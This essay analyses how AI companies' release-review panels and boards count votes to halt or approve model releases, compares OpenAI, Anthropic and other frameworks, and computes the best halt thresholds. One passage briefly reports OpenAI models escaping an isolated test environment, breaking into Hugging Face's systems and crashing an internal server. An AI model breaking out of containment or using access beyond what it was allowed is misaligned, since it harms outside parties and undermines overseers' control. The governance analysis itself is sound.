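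The remedy is to let directors stop a release without dismissing anyone, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit board, now can. A chief executive could still threaten to resign over a halt, which no voting rule can prevent. But the directors would be voting only on the release, and the chief executive would have to decide whether a two-week delay was worth resigning over.

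## What a missing vote does under each counting rule

A panel that can vote on a release alone, with nobody's job at stake, still has to decide how to count members who don't vote. The rule "a majority can halt the release" leaves this open. Vermeule (2005) argues in *Absolute Voting Rules* that any such rule must also specify what the majority is a majority of, and that this can matter more than whether the threshold is a half or two thirds. In his example, 51 of 100 legislators attend and vote, so a majority of the votes cast is 26. Requiring two thirds of the votes cast raises the number needed to 34, while requiring a majority of all members raises it to 51.

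### Six conditions for a halt

Some rules treat members who attend without voting differently from members who are absent, so the formulas have a separate term for each. Let n be the number of members, s the votes to stop, g the votes to go, a the members who attend but don't vote, and h the members who stay at home. Then n = s + g + a + h. Under an approval rule, a halt means that the release failed to win the majority it needed.

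| Majority of | Halting rule: halt if | Approval rule: halt if |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | s > g | g ≤ s |
| Members present | s > g + a | g ≤ s + a |
| All members | s > g + a + h (same as s > n/2) | g ≤ s + a + h (same as g ≤ n/2) |

Parliaments use all three denominators. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) reports that the Swedish parliament requires a majority of votes cast, the Finnish parliament a majority of members present, and the French and Spanish lower houses a majority of all members for certain important laws.

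Under a halting rule, requiring a majority of votes cast gives a different result from requiring a majority of all members when g < s ≤ n/2, that is, when the stop side leads but has no more than half the panel. With nine members, this covers every tally from 1–0 to 4–3 in favour of stopping. A majority of members present, the Australian definition of a simple majority, sets a threshold between the two, and its result depends on whether the non-voters are in the room.

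The counting rule determines when the default matters. If the panel counts only votes cast, a halting rule and an approval rule give different results only when the vote is tied. If it counts all members, they give different results whenever neither side reaches five votes, which could be most of the time on a panel with many absences.

A panel should decide whether abstentions count toward the total before anyone votes. In 2004, as Vermeule recounts, nine Philippine senators voted for a resolution accusing a controversial figure of fraud, none voted against it and nine abstained. The minority bloc declared victory, but the Senate's president then ruled that nine votes and nine abstentions made a tie, so the resolution had failed. His ruling in effect switched the Senate to an absolute-majority rule after the vote.

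### The same opinions under each rule

Suppose each of nine reviewers independently votes to stop with probability 0.5, votes to go with probability 0.2 and abstains with probability 0.3. These assumed probabilities describe a panel that leans towards stopping but has many abstainers.

Under an absolute-majority halting rule, only stop votes count, and a halt requires at least five. Each reviewer is as likely to vote to stop as not, so five or more stop votes are as likely as four or fewer, and the release halts in 50% of cases.

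If the panel counts votes cast, the go votes matter too. Writing A for all abstentions, present or absent, the probability of any particular tally is

9!/(s! g! A!) × 0.5^s × 0.2^g × 0.3^A.

The probability of four votes to stop, two to go and three abstentions is 1,260 × 0.0000675, or about 8.5%. The probabilities of all tallies in which s is greater than g add up to 83%. Ties account for 8%, and the go side leads in the remaining 9%.

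Now suppose the release needs five go votes. The probability of getting at least five is the sum of 9!/(k!(9 − k)!) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, which is about 2%, so the release halts in about 98% of cases.

| Rule | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| Halting rule, all members | 50% |
| Halting rule, votes cast | 83% |
| Approval rule, votes cast | 91% |
| Approval rule, all members | 98% |

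(A halting rule based on members present gives 50% if every abstainer is in the room and 83% if every abstainer is at home. If each is equally likely to be in either place, it gives about 63%.)

If everyone votes and the odds of a stop vote against a go vote stay at five to two, all four rules halt the release in 92% of cases. Abstention lowers that by 42 percentage points under the absolute-majority halting rule and by 9 points under the simple-majority one. The 9-point drop occurs mostly because abstention makes ties possible. If release needs five go votes, abstention raises the chance of a halt by 6 points.

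In 48% of cases, neither side has five votes. If a company requires a majority of all members, whoever chose the default effectively decides those cases.

The weakest part of the example is probably its assumption that reviewers act independently, because they read the same test reports and talk to each other. If all nine always acted alike, both halting rules would stop the release in 50% of cases and both approval rules would stop it in 80%, so the result would depend on the default and not on the denominator. Real panels presumably fall between these two extremes.

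### Voting games with abstention

The mathematical theory of voting power, which measures how much influence a rule gives each voter, long left out abstention. It used "simple voting games", in which a voter either belongs to the coalition voting yes or doesn't. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added abstention as a third option, so that a rule assigns an outcome to each possible division of the voters into those voting yes, those voting no and those abstaining.

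Under a simple majority, abstentions must be counted separately from go votes, because four stop votes win against two go votes but lose against five. This isn't necessary under an absolute majority, where abstaining has the same effect as voting to go.

Felsenthal and Machover (2002) found in *Models and reality* that scholars who used the two-option model also misdescribed the voting rules of the US legislature and the UN Security Council, as if abstaining were not a separate option. They suggest that the model had shaped how these scholars saw the rules. A release panel could easily make the same mistake, for instance by reporting "four of nine voted to stop" as though the other five had disagreed, even if some had abstained.

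The theory also can't supply the missing probabilities. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover explains that yes and no can be given equal chances because they are mirror images, but that nothing comparable fixes the chance of abstaining. He and Felsenthal used one third for each option and concede that a third seems too high for abstention. On a nine-member panel, equal thirds would produce a halt in 14% of cases under an absolute-majority halting rule, 42% under a simple-majority one and 86% if release needs five go votes. These percentages vary greatly with the assumptions, but the order of the rules stays the same.

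Laruelle and Valenciano also distinguish abstaining at the meeting from not attending. They describe a fourth kind of majority, which they had never seen in use, in which a declared abstention is neutral but an absence counts against the proposal. A proposal to halt would then pass only if s > g + h. This seems a bad rule for halting, since every reviewer who missed the meeting would help the release. If the vote is instead on approving the release, it passes only if g > s + h, which gives managers a reason to make sure that reviewers can attend.

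### The swing voter's curse

Some people abstain because their colleagues know more than they do, and this can be the best choice even when voting takes no time or effort. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example in which voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. All want the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others know only that it is high with probability 0.9.

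Uninformed voters do better to abstain and let the informed voters decide, even though voting for the status quo looks like the obvious choice. If all the uninformed vote for the status quo, one of their votes can change the result only when somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would have done that, because they know that the cost is low, so the uninformed vote changes the result only when it is a mistake. Voting for the alternative doesn't help either, because if all the uninformed did so, each would want to switch back.

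The argument assumes that decisions need a majority of votes cast. An example with nine reviewers shows what happens without that assumption. All nine want to stop a dangerous model and release a safe one. One understands the biological-weapons tests and knows whether the model is safe. The other eight think there is a 90% chance that it is safe. The table shows the chance of a wrong decision under a halting rule.

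| What the other eight do | Majority of votes cast | Majority of all members |
|---|---|---|
| All vote to go | 10% | 10% |
| All abstain | 0% | 10% |
| Four vote to stop, four abstain | 90% | 0% |

If the panel counts only votes cast and the expert's eight colleagues abstain, the expert decides. Under the absolute-majority rule, the same eight abstentions mean the model is released however the expert votes, just as if all eight had voted to release it. The expert can decide only if four colleagues vote to stop a model they believe is probably safe. The colleagues would have to understand this and agree on which four should do it.

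(An approval rule that requires five go votes has the opposite problem. Eight abstentions would hold back a safe model, and four colleagues would have to vote for a release they can't assess.)

Deferring to experts is risky even under a simple majority. If the one expert misses the meeting and everyone else abstains, the vote is 0–0 and a halting rule lets the release go ahead. Deferring also assumes that the reviewers would want the same thing if they knew the facts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer allow for voters who always favour one side, and find that uninformed voters should first offset any imbalance between these partisans and only then abstain. If two of the eight other reviewers always vote to release, two of the rest should vote to stop and the remaining four should abstain, so that the expert's vote decides.

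Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, dealt with an error in the original paper, but the reader can check the panel example by hand. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) provides experimental support, reporting that participants behaved as if they were aware of the curse, although they didn't fully offset the committed voters. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the theory to voters who all have some evidence, of varying quality, and shows that many of them still do best to ignore it and abstain. This is closer to a real panel, where few reviewers know nothing and the less expert ones may reasonably defer.

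### When turning up helps the other side

With a simple majority, two people could halt a release while seven are away. A quorum is the usual protection, but it gives some members a reason to stay away.

Suppose again that the panel requires at least six votes to be cast, and that a motion to halt the release passes by four votes to two. If either supporter of the release had stayed away, the motion would have failed for lack of a quorum, so their votes against the halt allowed it to pass.

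The literature usually calls this the no-show paradox. (The name "quorum paradox" also exists, but Felsenthal (1991), in *Averting the quorum paradox*, uses it for a different oddity: a larger meeting can be less likely to reach the decision that the full body would have reached. If each of nine members independently favours a motion with probability 0.6, seven of them will match the full panel 88% of the time and eight only 86%, because eight can tie and a tied motion fails.)

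Opponents of a referendum proposal can sometimes defeat it by abstaining. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* gives an example in which 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% plans to abstain. If half the electorate must vote, the 5% can win by staying at home. Something close to this happened in Italy in 2005, when the Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged voters to abstain from a referendum on fertility treatment and embryo research. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) reports that about 88% of those who voted wanted to lift the research limits, but turnout was only around a quarter and the proposal failed.

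Maniquet and Morelli show that a turnout quorum can also produce the opposite error. If opponents of a proposal stay away to defeat the quorum but enough supporters vote to meet it anyway, the proposal passes even though most people were against it. On a panel with a quorum of four votes, five members who support a release could stay away from a vote to block it and lose 4–0.

Their remedy is to require a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. A motion to halt would then need more stop votes than go votes, and at least, say, four stop votes. A supporter of the release can never help the motion by voting against it, and so gains nothing by staying away.

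Slovenia uses this combination in referendums on laws, with the same default as a halting rule. On 6 December 2026 voters rejected a package of economic measures, with almost 59% against. Reporter's *Referendum* (2026) explains that rejection required about 340,000 votes against the law, and *Kvorum dosežen, zakon je zavrnjen* (2026) reports more than 420,000. The Council of Europe's guidelines (2022) advise against minimums of this kind as well as turnout quorums, except on fundamental constitutional questions. That advice is for electorates of millions, where abstention is common and a fixed share of all voters may be out of reach. Four votes out of nine is much easier to reach, provided that the reviewers have had time to read the results.

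An absolute majority also removes the incentive to stay away, since voting to go ahead, abstaining and being absent all have the same effect. Vermeule compares its protection of absent members to insurance, with the extra effort of gathering enough votes as the premium. He also reports that Dougherty and Edward, in an early draft that was the only other extended treatment he knew of, favoured simple majority on most measures of welfare. But they left out strategic voting, and an absolute majority does best when members vote strategically.

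Protection against a minority acting while the majority is away matters less on a release panel. Vermeule worries that such a minority could pass a law, which can be hard to undo. If three reviewers halt a release while six colleagues are travelling, the six can lift the halt when they return, and the release is delayed until then.

### What an abstention can mean

Whether a rule suits a panel depends partly on why its members abstain. An indifferent reviewer wants to avoid affecting the result. They can do this by abstaining if the panel counts votes cast, but they have to leave the room if it counts members present. Laruelle and Valenciano point out that an indifferent voter has no way to stay neutral under an absolute majority.

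A reviewer who doesn't vote may instead be tolerating the release, having doubts about it but still finding it acceptable, much as the French Socialists disliked Lecornu's government but chose not to bring it down. An absolute-majority halting rule fits this case well, because the missing vote helps a release that the reviewer accepts.

Someone with a conflict of interest shouldn't affect the result, so that person should be taken out of n. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh* (1983), five of the eight available judges on a US appeals court voted for a rehearing before the full court. They lost because the court had ten judges and five was only half. Vermeule notes that several other appeals courts leave disqualified judges out of the total. Under that rule, two recusals on the nine-member panel would count like two vacant seats, and four votes would be enough.

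Missing evidence is the hardest case to reconcile with the French default. Machover cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who condemned legislators for failing to vote but defended those who openly said they couldn't decide. Roman jurors could answer *non liquet*, "it is not clear", and Bentham wanted a third list for such "neuter" votes. He thought a large number of them would show an assembly that it had not finished deliberating. If three of nine reviewers say they can't judge a model because the tests are incomplete, the sensible response is to finish the tests. Under an absolute-majority halting rule, their statements instead have the same effect as votes for immediate release.

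Vermeule observes that an absolute-majority rule lets people defeat a motion without openly opposing it, since an absence might be due to illness or other business. He thinks this can be good when people would otherwise give in to pressure. But it protects only those who want the motion to fail. On a motion to halt, those are the people who agree with management and need protection least. A frightened reviewer who wants a halt has to vote for it. If the release needed five go votes instead, the same reviewer could help hold it up by not voting.

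## Who can stop a release at AI companies today

At the largest AI companies, one or two senior people normally have to approve a release before it goes ahead. The board gets involved later, if at all, and the release proceeds unless the board acts. A typical company therefore has an approval rule for its managers and a halting rule for its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to arrangements in which a body outside management may have to approve a release first.

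### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Under this policy, a release goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews model risks.
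2. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards.
3. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The SAG can't hold up a release by failing to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can decide without it, and the framework spells out that "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". (In the US Senate, a filibuster delays a vote by prolonging the debate.)

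No one has to outvote the SAG either, because the chief executive could approve a release even if all its members opposed it. The leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, as well as the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. In the French comparison, the chief executive is the government, so this is an approval rule in which the government itself gives the approval.

The release waits if the chief executive does nothing. The chief executive can go ahead if the SAG does nothing, and that decision stands if the board does nothing.

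The framework clearly covers any frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, internal AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes to an existing model's deployment, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, which makes it harder for managers to avoid a review by calling a major release a minor update. But the leadership, which decides on releases, also has the final say on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the SAG.

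OpenAI's framework requires one kind of halt without a vote. If a model's capabilities are "Critical", meaning they create a new kind of threat, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would meet this threshold if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

This provision had its first test in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during tests. It was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, which it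 did in cybersecurity.

By then OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, on 28 August. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objected that the framework still contained no safeguards for Critical models. The April 2025 framework was still in force that September. OpenAI had announced some safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and tighter network access, but the campaign called them improvised. Even with an automatic stop, someone must judge when the safeguards are good enough to lift it, and OpenAI made that judgement before writing down the standard.

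### An approval right and a power to halt

At first, the SSC could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 the SSC gained the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns.

A year later OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a public mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and both obtained concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these conditions on safety decisions:

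- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
- The corporation must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security.
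- The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework alone, but not this agreement. Both parties must consent in writing to end it, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

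The third condition amounts to an approval rule and the fourth to a halting rule, so they set opposite defaults. The Preparedness Framework is closer to a halting rule, since it mentions review and reversal but no prior approval by the committee.

The two powers may be meant to work together, so that the SSC must approve a model before its first release and can still halt it afterwards. That would be sensible, because if the committee did nothing, an unreleased model would stay unreleased and a released one would stay available. It would also fit the agreement's statement that the approval right is "consistent with current practice", and the comment by the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, reported by Fortune (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

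Outsiders can't check this reading because, as of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained which actions count as "relating to safety and security". If an ordinary launch doesn't count, the approval right may cover much less than its name suggests.

### How a Delaware board counts votes

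OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law sets a default voting rule for boards, which a corporation's charter or bylaws can change. A majority of the directors must attend, and a motion passes if a majority of those present vote for it. Board committees have the same default rule.

Delaware's default is therefore a majority of members present, one of the counting rules compared earlier. If a director attends but abstains on a motion, this has the same effect as voting against it, while an absent director isn't counted.

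If every director attends, the Delaware rule requires as many votes as the French one, which is five on a board of nine. If only five attend, three votes are enough under the Delaware rule, while the French rule would still require five.

Directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in September 2024 to give the SSC its authority. Written consent is a poor way to stop a release quickly, because a single director who doesn't answer an email can prevent the halt.

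Because an abstention counts against any motion, the result can depend on whether the directors vote to approve a release or to halt it. Suppose a committee of four follows the Delaware rule, all four attend, and they split two against two. A motion to approve and a motion to halt would each get two votes out of four and fail. The release therefore waits if it needs the committee's approval, and goes ahead if the committee only has the power to halt it.

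The SSC had four members in September 2024: Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. It still had four in November 2025. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, would join the committee, which would bring it to five members if none of the earlier four has left.

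(Christiano also joined the nonprofit's board, and is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's. He therefore appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that California's agreement required by late October 2026.)

A fifth member rules out a tie only if all five vote. The table shows what happens under the Delaware rule in several cases.

| Members present | For release | Against release | Abstaining | If release needs approval | If the SSC must vote to halt |
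|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Waits | Stops |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

In the second row, twice as many members oppose the release as support it, but it still goes ahead if the committee has only the power to halt it. In the third row, twice as many support the release as oppose it, but it does not go ahead if it needs the committee's approval.

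These cases need not be rare. If four members are each equally likely to favour or oppose a release, independently of one another, they split evenly 37.5% of the time. If five members all vote, one side always has a majority. If one of the five attends but abstains, there is again a 37.5% chance that neither side gets the three votes it needs. Real committee members discuss the evidence and influence each other, so they would probably split evenly less often.

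This assumes the SSC follows Delaware's default. California's agreement gives no quorum or voting rule for the committee, and the unpublished resolution could set a different one.

### What the committee has done

Kolter testified about how the SSC works in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee asked for information or data before its "final review", which ended up delaying the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

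His second point is more informative about the default, because it suggests that the SSC has something like an approval right in practice. A request for more data delays a release only if the release is waiting for the committee to finish. Under a pure halting rule, managers could launch the model while they looked for the data. But managers may have waited out of courtesy, or because they expected a formal halt if they didn't.

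The two formal requests are harder to interpret. Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, and nobody resisted, so the requests don't show whether it could have enforced them. The public doesn't know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

The committee's role before a release also leaves out much of what happens inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

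Nobody had to approve each day of testing, so the tests continued until someone stopped them. An approval right that applied only to releases would not have covered them. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the warning signs, although OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

OpenAI proposed a different default for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September. It argued that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so a run without that documentation would stop. OpenAI described full safety cases (detailed arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable) as an aspiration, and it was still writing the framework that would make these practices official.

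### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee with special responsibility for the policy, must approve the risk assessment and the deployment. They then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body meant to be independent of shareholders' interests.

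Either the chief executive or the RSO can hold up a release by not approving it. On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's procedure, in which the chief executive can overrule every adviser. How much stricter it is in practice depends on whether the RSO is free to disagree with the chief executive.

The ordinary procedure works like a halting rule for the board and the LTBT. They learn of the decision after the two executives have made it, and the release can proceed before they reply. Directors who wanted to stop it would have to propose a motion and win a majority of those present.

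The default changes if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already create much the same risk. In that case, the release must wait until both the board and the LTBT explicitly approve it.

Suppose nine directors attend a meeting. Four support a release, one opposes it and four abstain. Under the ordinary procedure, a motion to halt gets only one vote, so the release goes ahead. If the case for release rests largely on marginal risk, a motion to approve needs five votes. It gets four, so the release waits. The LTBT would also have to approve. It would use its own voting rule, because Delaware's rule for directors doesn't apply to a trust's members.

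There is good reason to treat this argument differently, because any company can use it and each release makes it easier for the next company to use. If several companies relax their safeguards because the others have, the total risk can grow even though each correctly says that its own contribution was small.

OpenAI also allows for marginal risk. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The chief executive decides whether the company has met these conditions. Anthropic's rule involves people who did not propose the release, which seems to protect better against wishful thinking.

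The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "major role". If the chief executive and the RSO judge whether the argument played a major role, they also choose whether the board's silence helps or blocks the release. A French prime minister has a similar choice between asking for a confidence vote and waiting for a censure motion. The LTBT could reduce the problem by deciding itself when the exception applies.

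Earlier changes in 2026 gave the LTBT more ways to look into the matters reported to it. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), version 3.2 in April let the trust request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which quantify the risks from its deployed models. The trust also gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers and the right to regular briefings. If the trust doesn't approve a reviewer, that may delay the review without delaying any release.

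Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, also from April, clarified that the company may still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.0 had dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Development therefore still continues unless someone with authority decides to pause it.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides on releases. These descriptions come from 2025 documents, which the companies may since have revised.

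Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds can become generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives executive officers or their delegates the final decision on a recommendation to deploy. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, assigned the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards.

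In all three cases, a release does not go ahead if the decision-makers do nothing. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied more on numerical test thresholds and on "risk owners" for the main areas of risk, and it described no vote on a release.

None of the four companies gave a quorum or a required number of votes in these documents. The omission matters most where a group decides, because the same votes can approve a release under one counting rule and not under another. If the chair decides after hearing the others, as at OpenAI's SAG, the tally doesn't matter. A company can describe any of these arrangements as approval by a governance body.

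### What the law requires before a release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers release frontier models without the state's approval. They must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company decides who approves a release.

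This gives companies some reason to promise less in the framework that counts legally. OpenAI uses a separate document for the law, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that it omits, among other things, the duty to stop developing Critical models. OpenAI (2026) said on publication that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

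In the newer document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If the risks are acceptable, the model "may be approved". OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of the approval, so the decision still belongs to the chief executive or a delegate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for published frameworks and reports. The bill that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

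The EU's Code of Practice sets the strictest requirements of the three for the decision itself. Companies that sign it may proceed only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Before they put a model on the market, they must also prepare a report on it for the European AI Office. But the company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, and it doesn't need the Office's consent to launch.

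The code also involves the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which supplies OpenAI's models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk there. OpenAI's framework does not specify whether they must approve a release or can only object to one.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market, and to fine the provider if it refuses. This amounts to a halting rule in which the regulator acts as the opposition, because the model stays on sale unless the regulator intervenes.

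### The companies compared

| Company and procedure | Who decides | Who can stop the decision | What silence does | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Chief executive or delegate, after advice from the SAG | The board | Chief executive silent: release waits. SAG or board silent: release can go ahead | None for the SAG, whose chair decides; Delaware default for the board unless its own rules differ |
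| OpenAI, agreement with California (October 2025) | The corporation, subject to the SSC's "effective approval right" | The SSC | Under the approval right, release waits; under the power to halt, it goes ahead | Unpublished for the SSC |
| Anthropic, ordinary release (policy 3.4, July 2026) | Chief executive and RSO together | The board, which learns of the decision afterwards along with the LTBT | Either executive silent: release waits. Board and LTBT silent: it goes ahead | Both executives must approve; Delaware default for the board unless its own rules differ |
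| Anthropic, release that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive and RSO, then the board and LTBT | Any of the four, by not approving | Release waits | Delaware default for the board unless its own rules differ; separate rule for the LTBT |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An internal governance body, for models past a danger threshold | The same body, by not approving | Release waits | Not given in the framework |
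| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers, by not approving | Release waits | Not given in the framework |
| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team | The same team, by not approving | Release waits | Not given in the framework |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not clearly assigned; test thresholds guide the decision | Not clearly assigned | Unclear | Not given in the framework |

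## How many votes should stop a release

The French rule would require five votes from a panel of nine to stop a release, whatever the model could do. A panel can do better by choosing the number according to how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. Halting a safe model makes users wait and loses the company money, while releasing a dangerous one may lead to deaths.

### When a halt is worth it

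Let p be the probability that a release would cause serious harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of halting a model that was safe after all. Releasing has an expected loss of pL. A halt is a mistake only if the model was safe, so halting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The panel should halt if pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If a harmful release is 50 times as bad as a needless halt, a release should be stopped when the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Waiting until harm is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

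(The formula assumes that a justified halt costs nothing and prevents the whole loss. Both assumptions favour halting somewhat, since a company may fix a dangerous model badly and release it a month later.)

The harder problem is that nobody knows p. Counting votes is a crude way to estimate it.

### Three votes out of nine

Suppose that 5% of the models a panel reviews are dangerous. Each of nine reviewers votes to stop a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. L is 50 and C is 1. These numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

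If a halt needs k votes, the expected loss per model is

0.05 × 50 × P(fewer than k stop votes, if dangerous) + 0.95 × 1 × P(at least k stop votes, if safe).

| Stop votes needed | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 61% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 23% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.67 |

Three votes is the best threshold. Requiring five, as the French rule would, produces about six times the loss, nearly all of it from releasing dangerous models. A five-vote threshold is still better than having no panel, since the average loss per model would be 2.5 if every model were released and 0.95 if every model were halted.

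The reason is how much each vote changes the probability that the model is dangerous. A reviewer is six times as likely to vote to stop a dangerous model as a safe one (0.6/0.1), and 4/9 as likely not to vote to stop it (0.4/0.9). If the odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 19, exactly two stop votes imply a 0.6% chance of danger, which is below the 2% at which halting becomes worthwhile. Three imply 8%, four imply 54% and five imply 94%. Under the French rule, a release with four votes against it goes ahead even though the model is more likely than not to be dangerous.

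The best threshold changes slowly as the stakes rise:

| Loss from a harmful release (needless halt = 1) | Best number of stop votes |
|---|---|
| 0.06 to 0.85 | 5 |
| 0.85 to 11 | 4 |
| 11 to 154 | 3 |
| 154 to 2,080 | 2 |
| 2,080 to 28,080 | 1 |

Requiring five votes to stop a release is right only if a harmful release would do less damage than a needless halt. That could be true of a minor update whose worst failure is an embarrassing answer, if customers have already planned around the launch date. It seems very unlikely to be true of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

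The best threshold also depends on the other assumptions. With L still at 50, it is four votes if only 1% of models are dangerous and two votes if 20% are. If reviewers are timid and each votes to stop a dangerous model with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the best threshold is two votes. A company whose staff hesitate to oppose management should therefore require fewer votes to stop a release.

Even with the best threshold, three votes, about half of the models the panel stops are safe. Managers who tracked the panel's record might see these false alarms and wrongly conclude that the threshold was too low.

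### What the theory of juries adds

The best-known result on group decisions is more favourable to majorities. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors judge independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty for very large juries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

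The theorem applies to the panel, but the panel has only nine members. If each reviewer recognises a dangerous model 60% of the time, a majority of a nine-member panel recognises it 73% of the time. With 99 members, a majority would do so about 98% of the time. Under the same assumptions, though, even a panel of 99 should halt a release after 31 stop votes rather than wait for a majority, because reviewers so rarely vote to stop a safe model.

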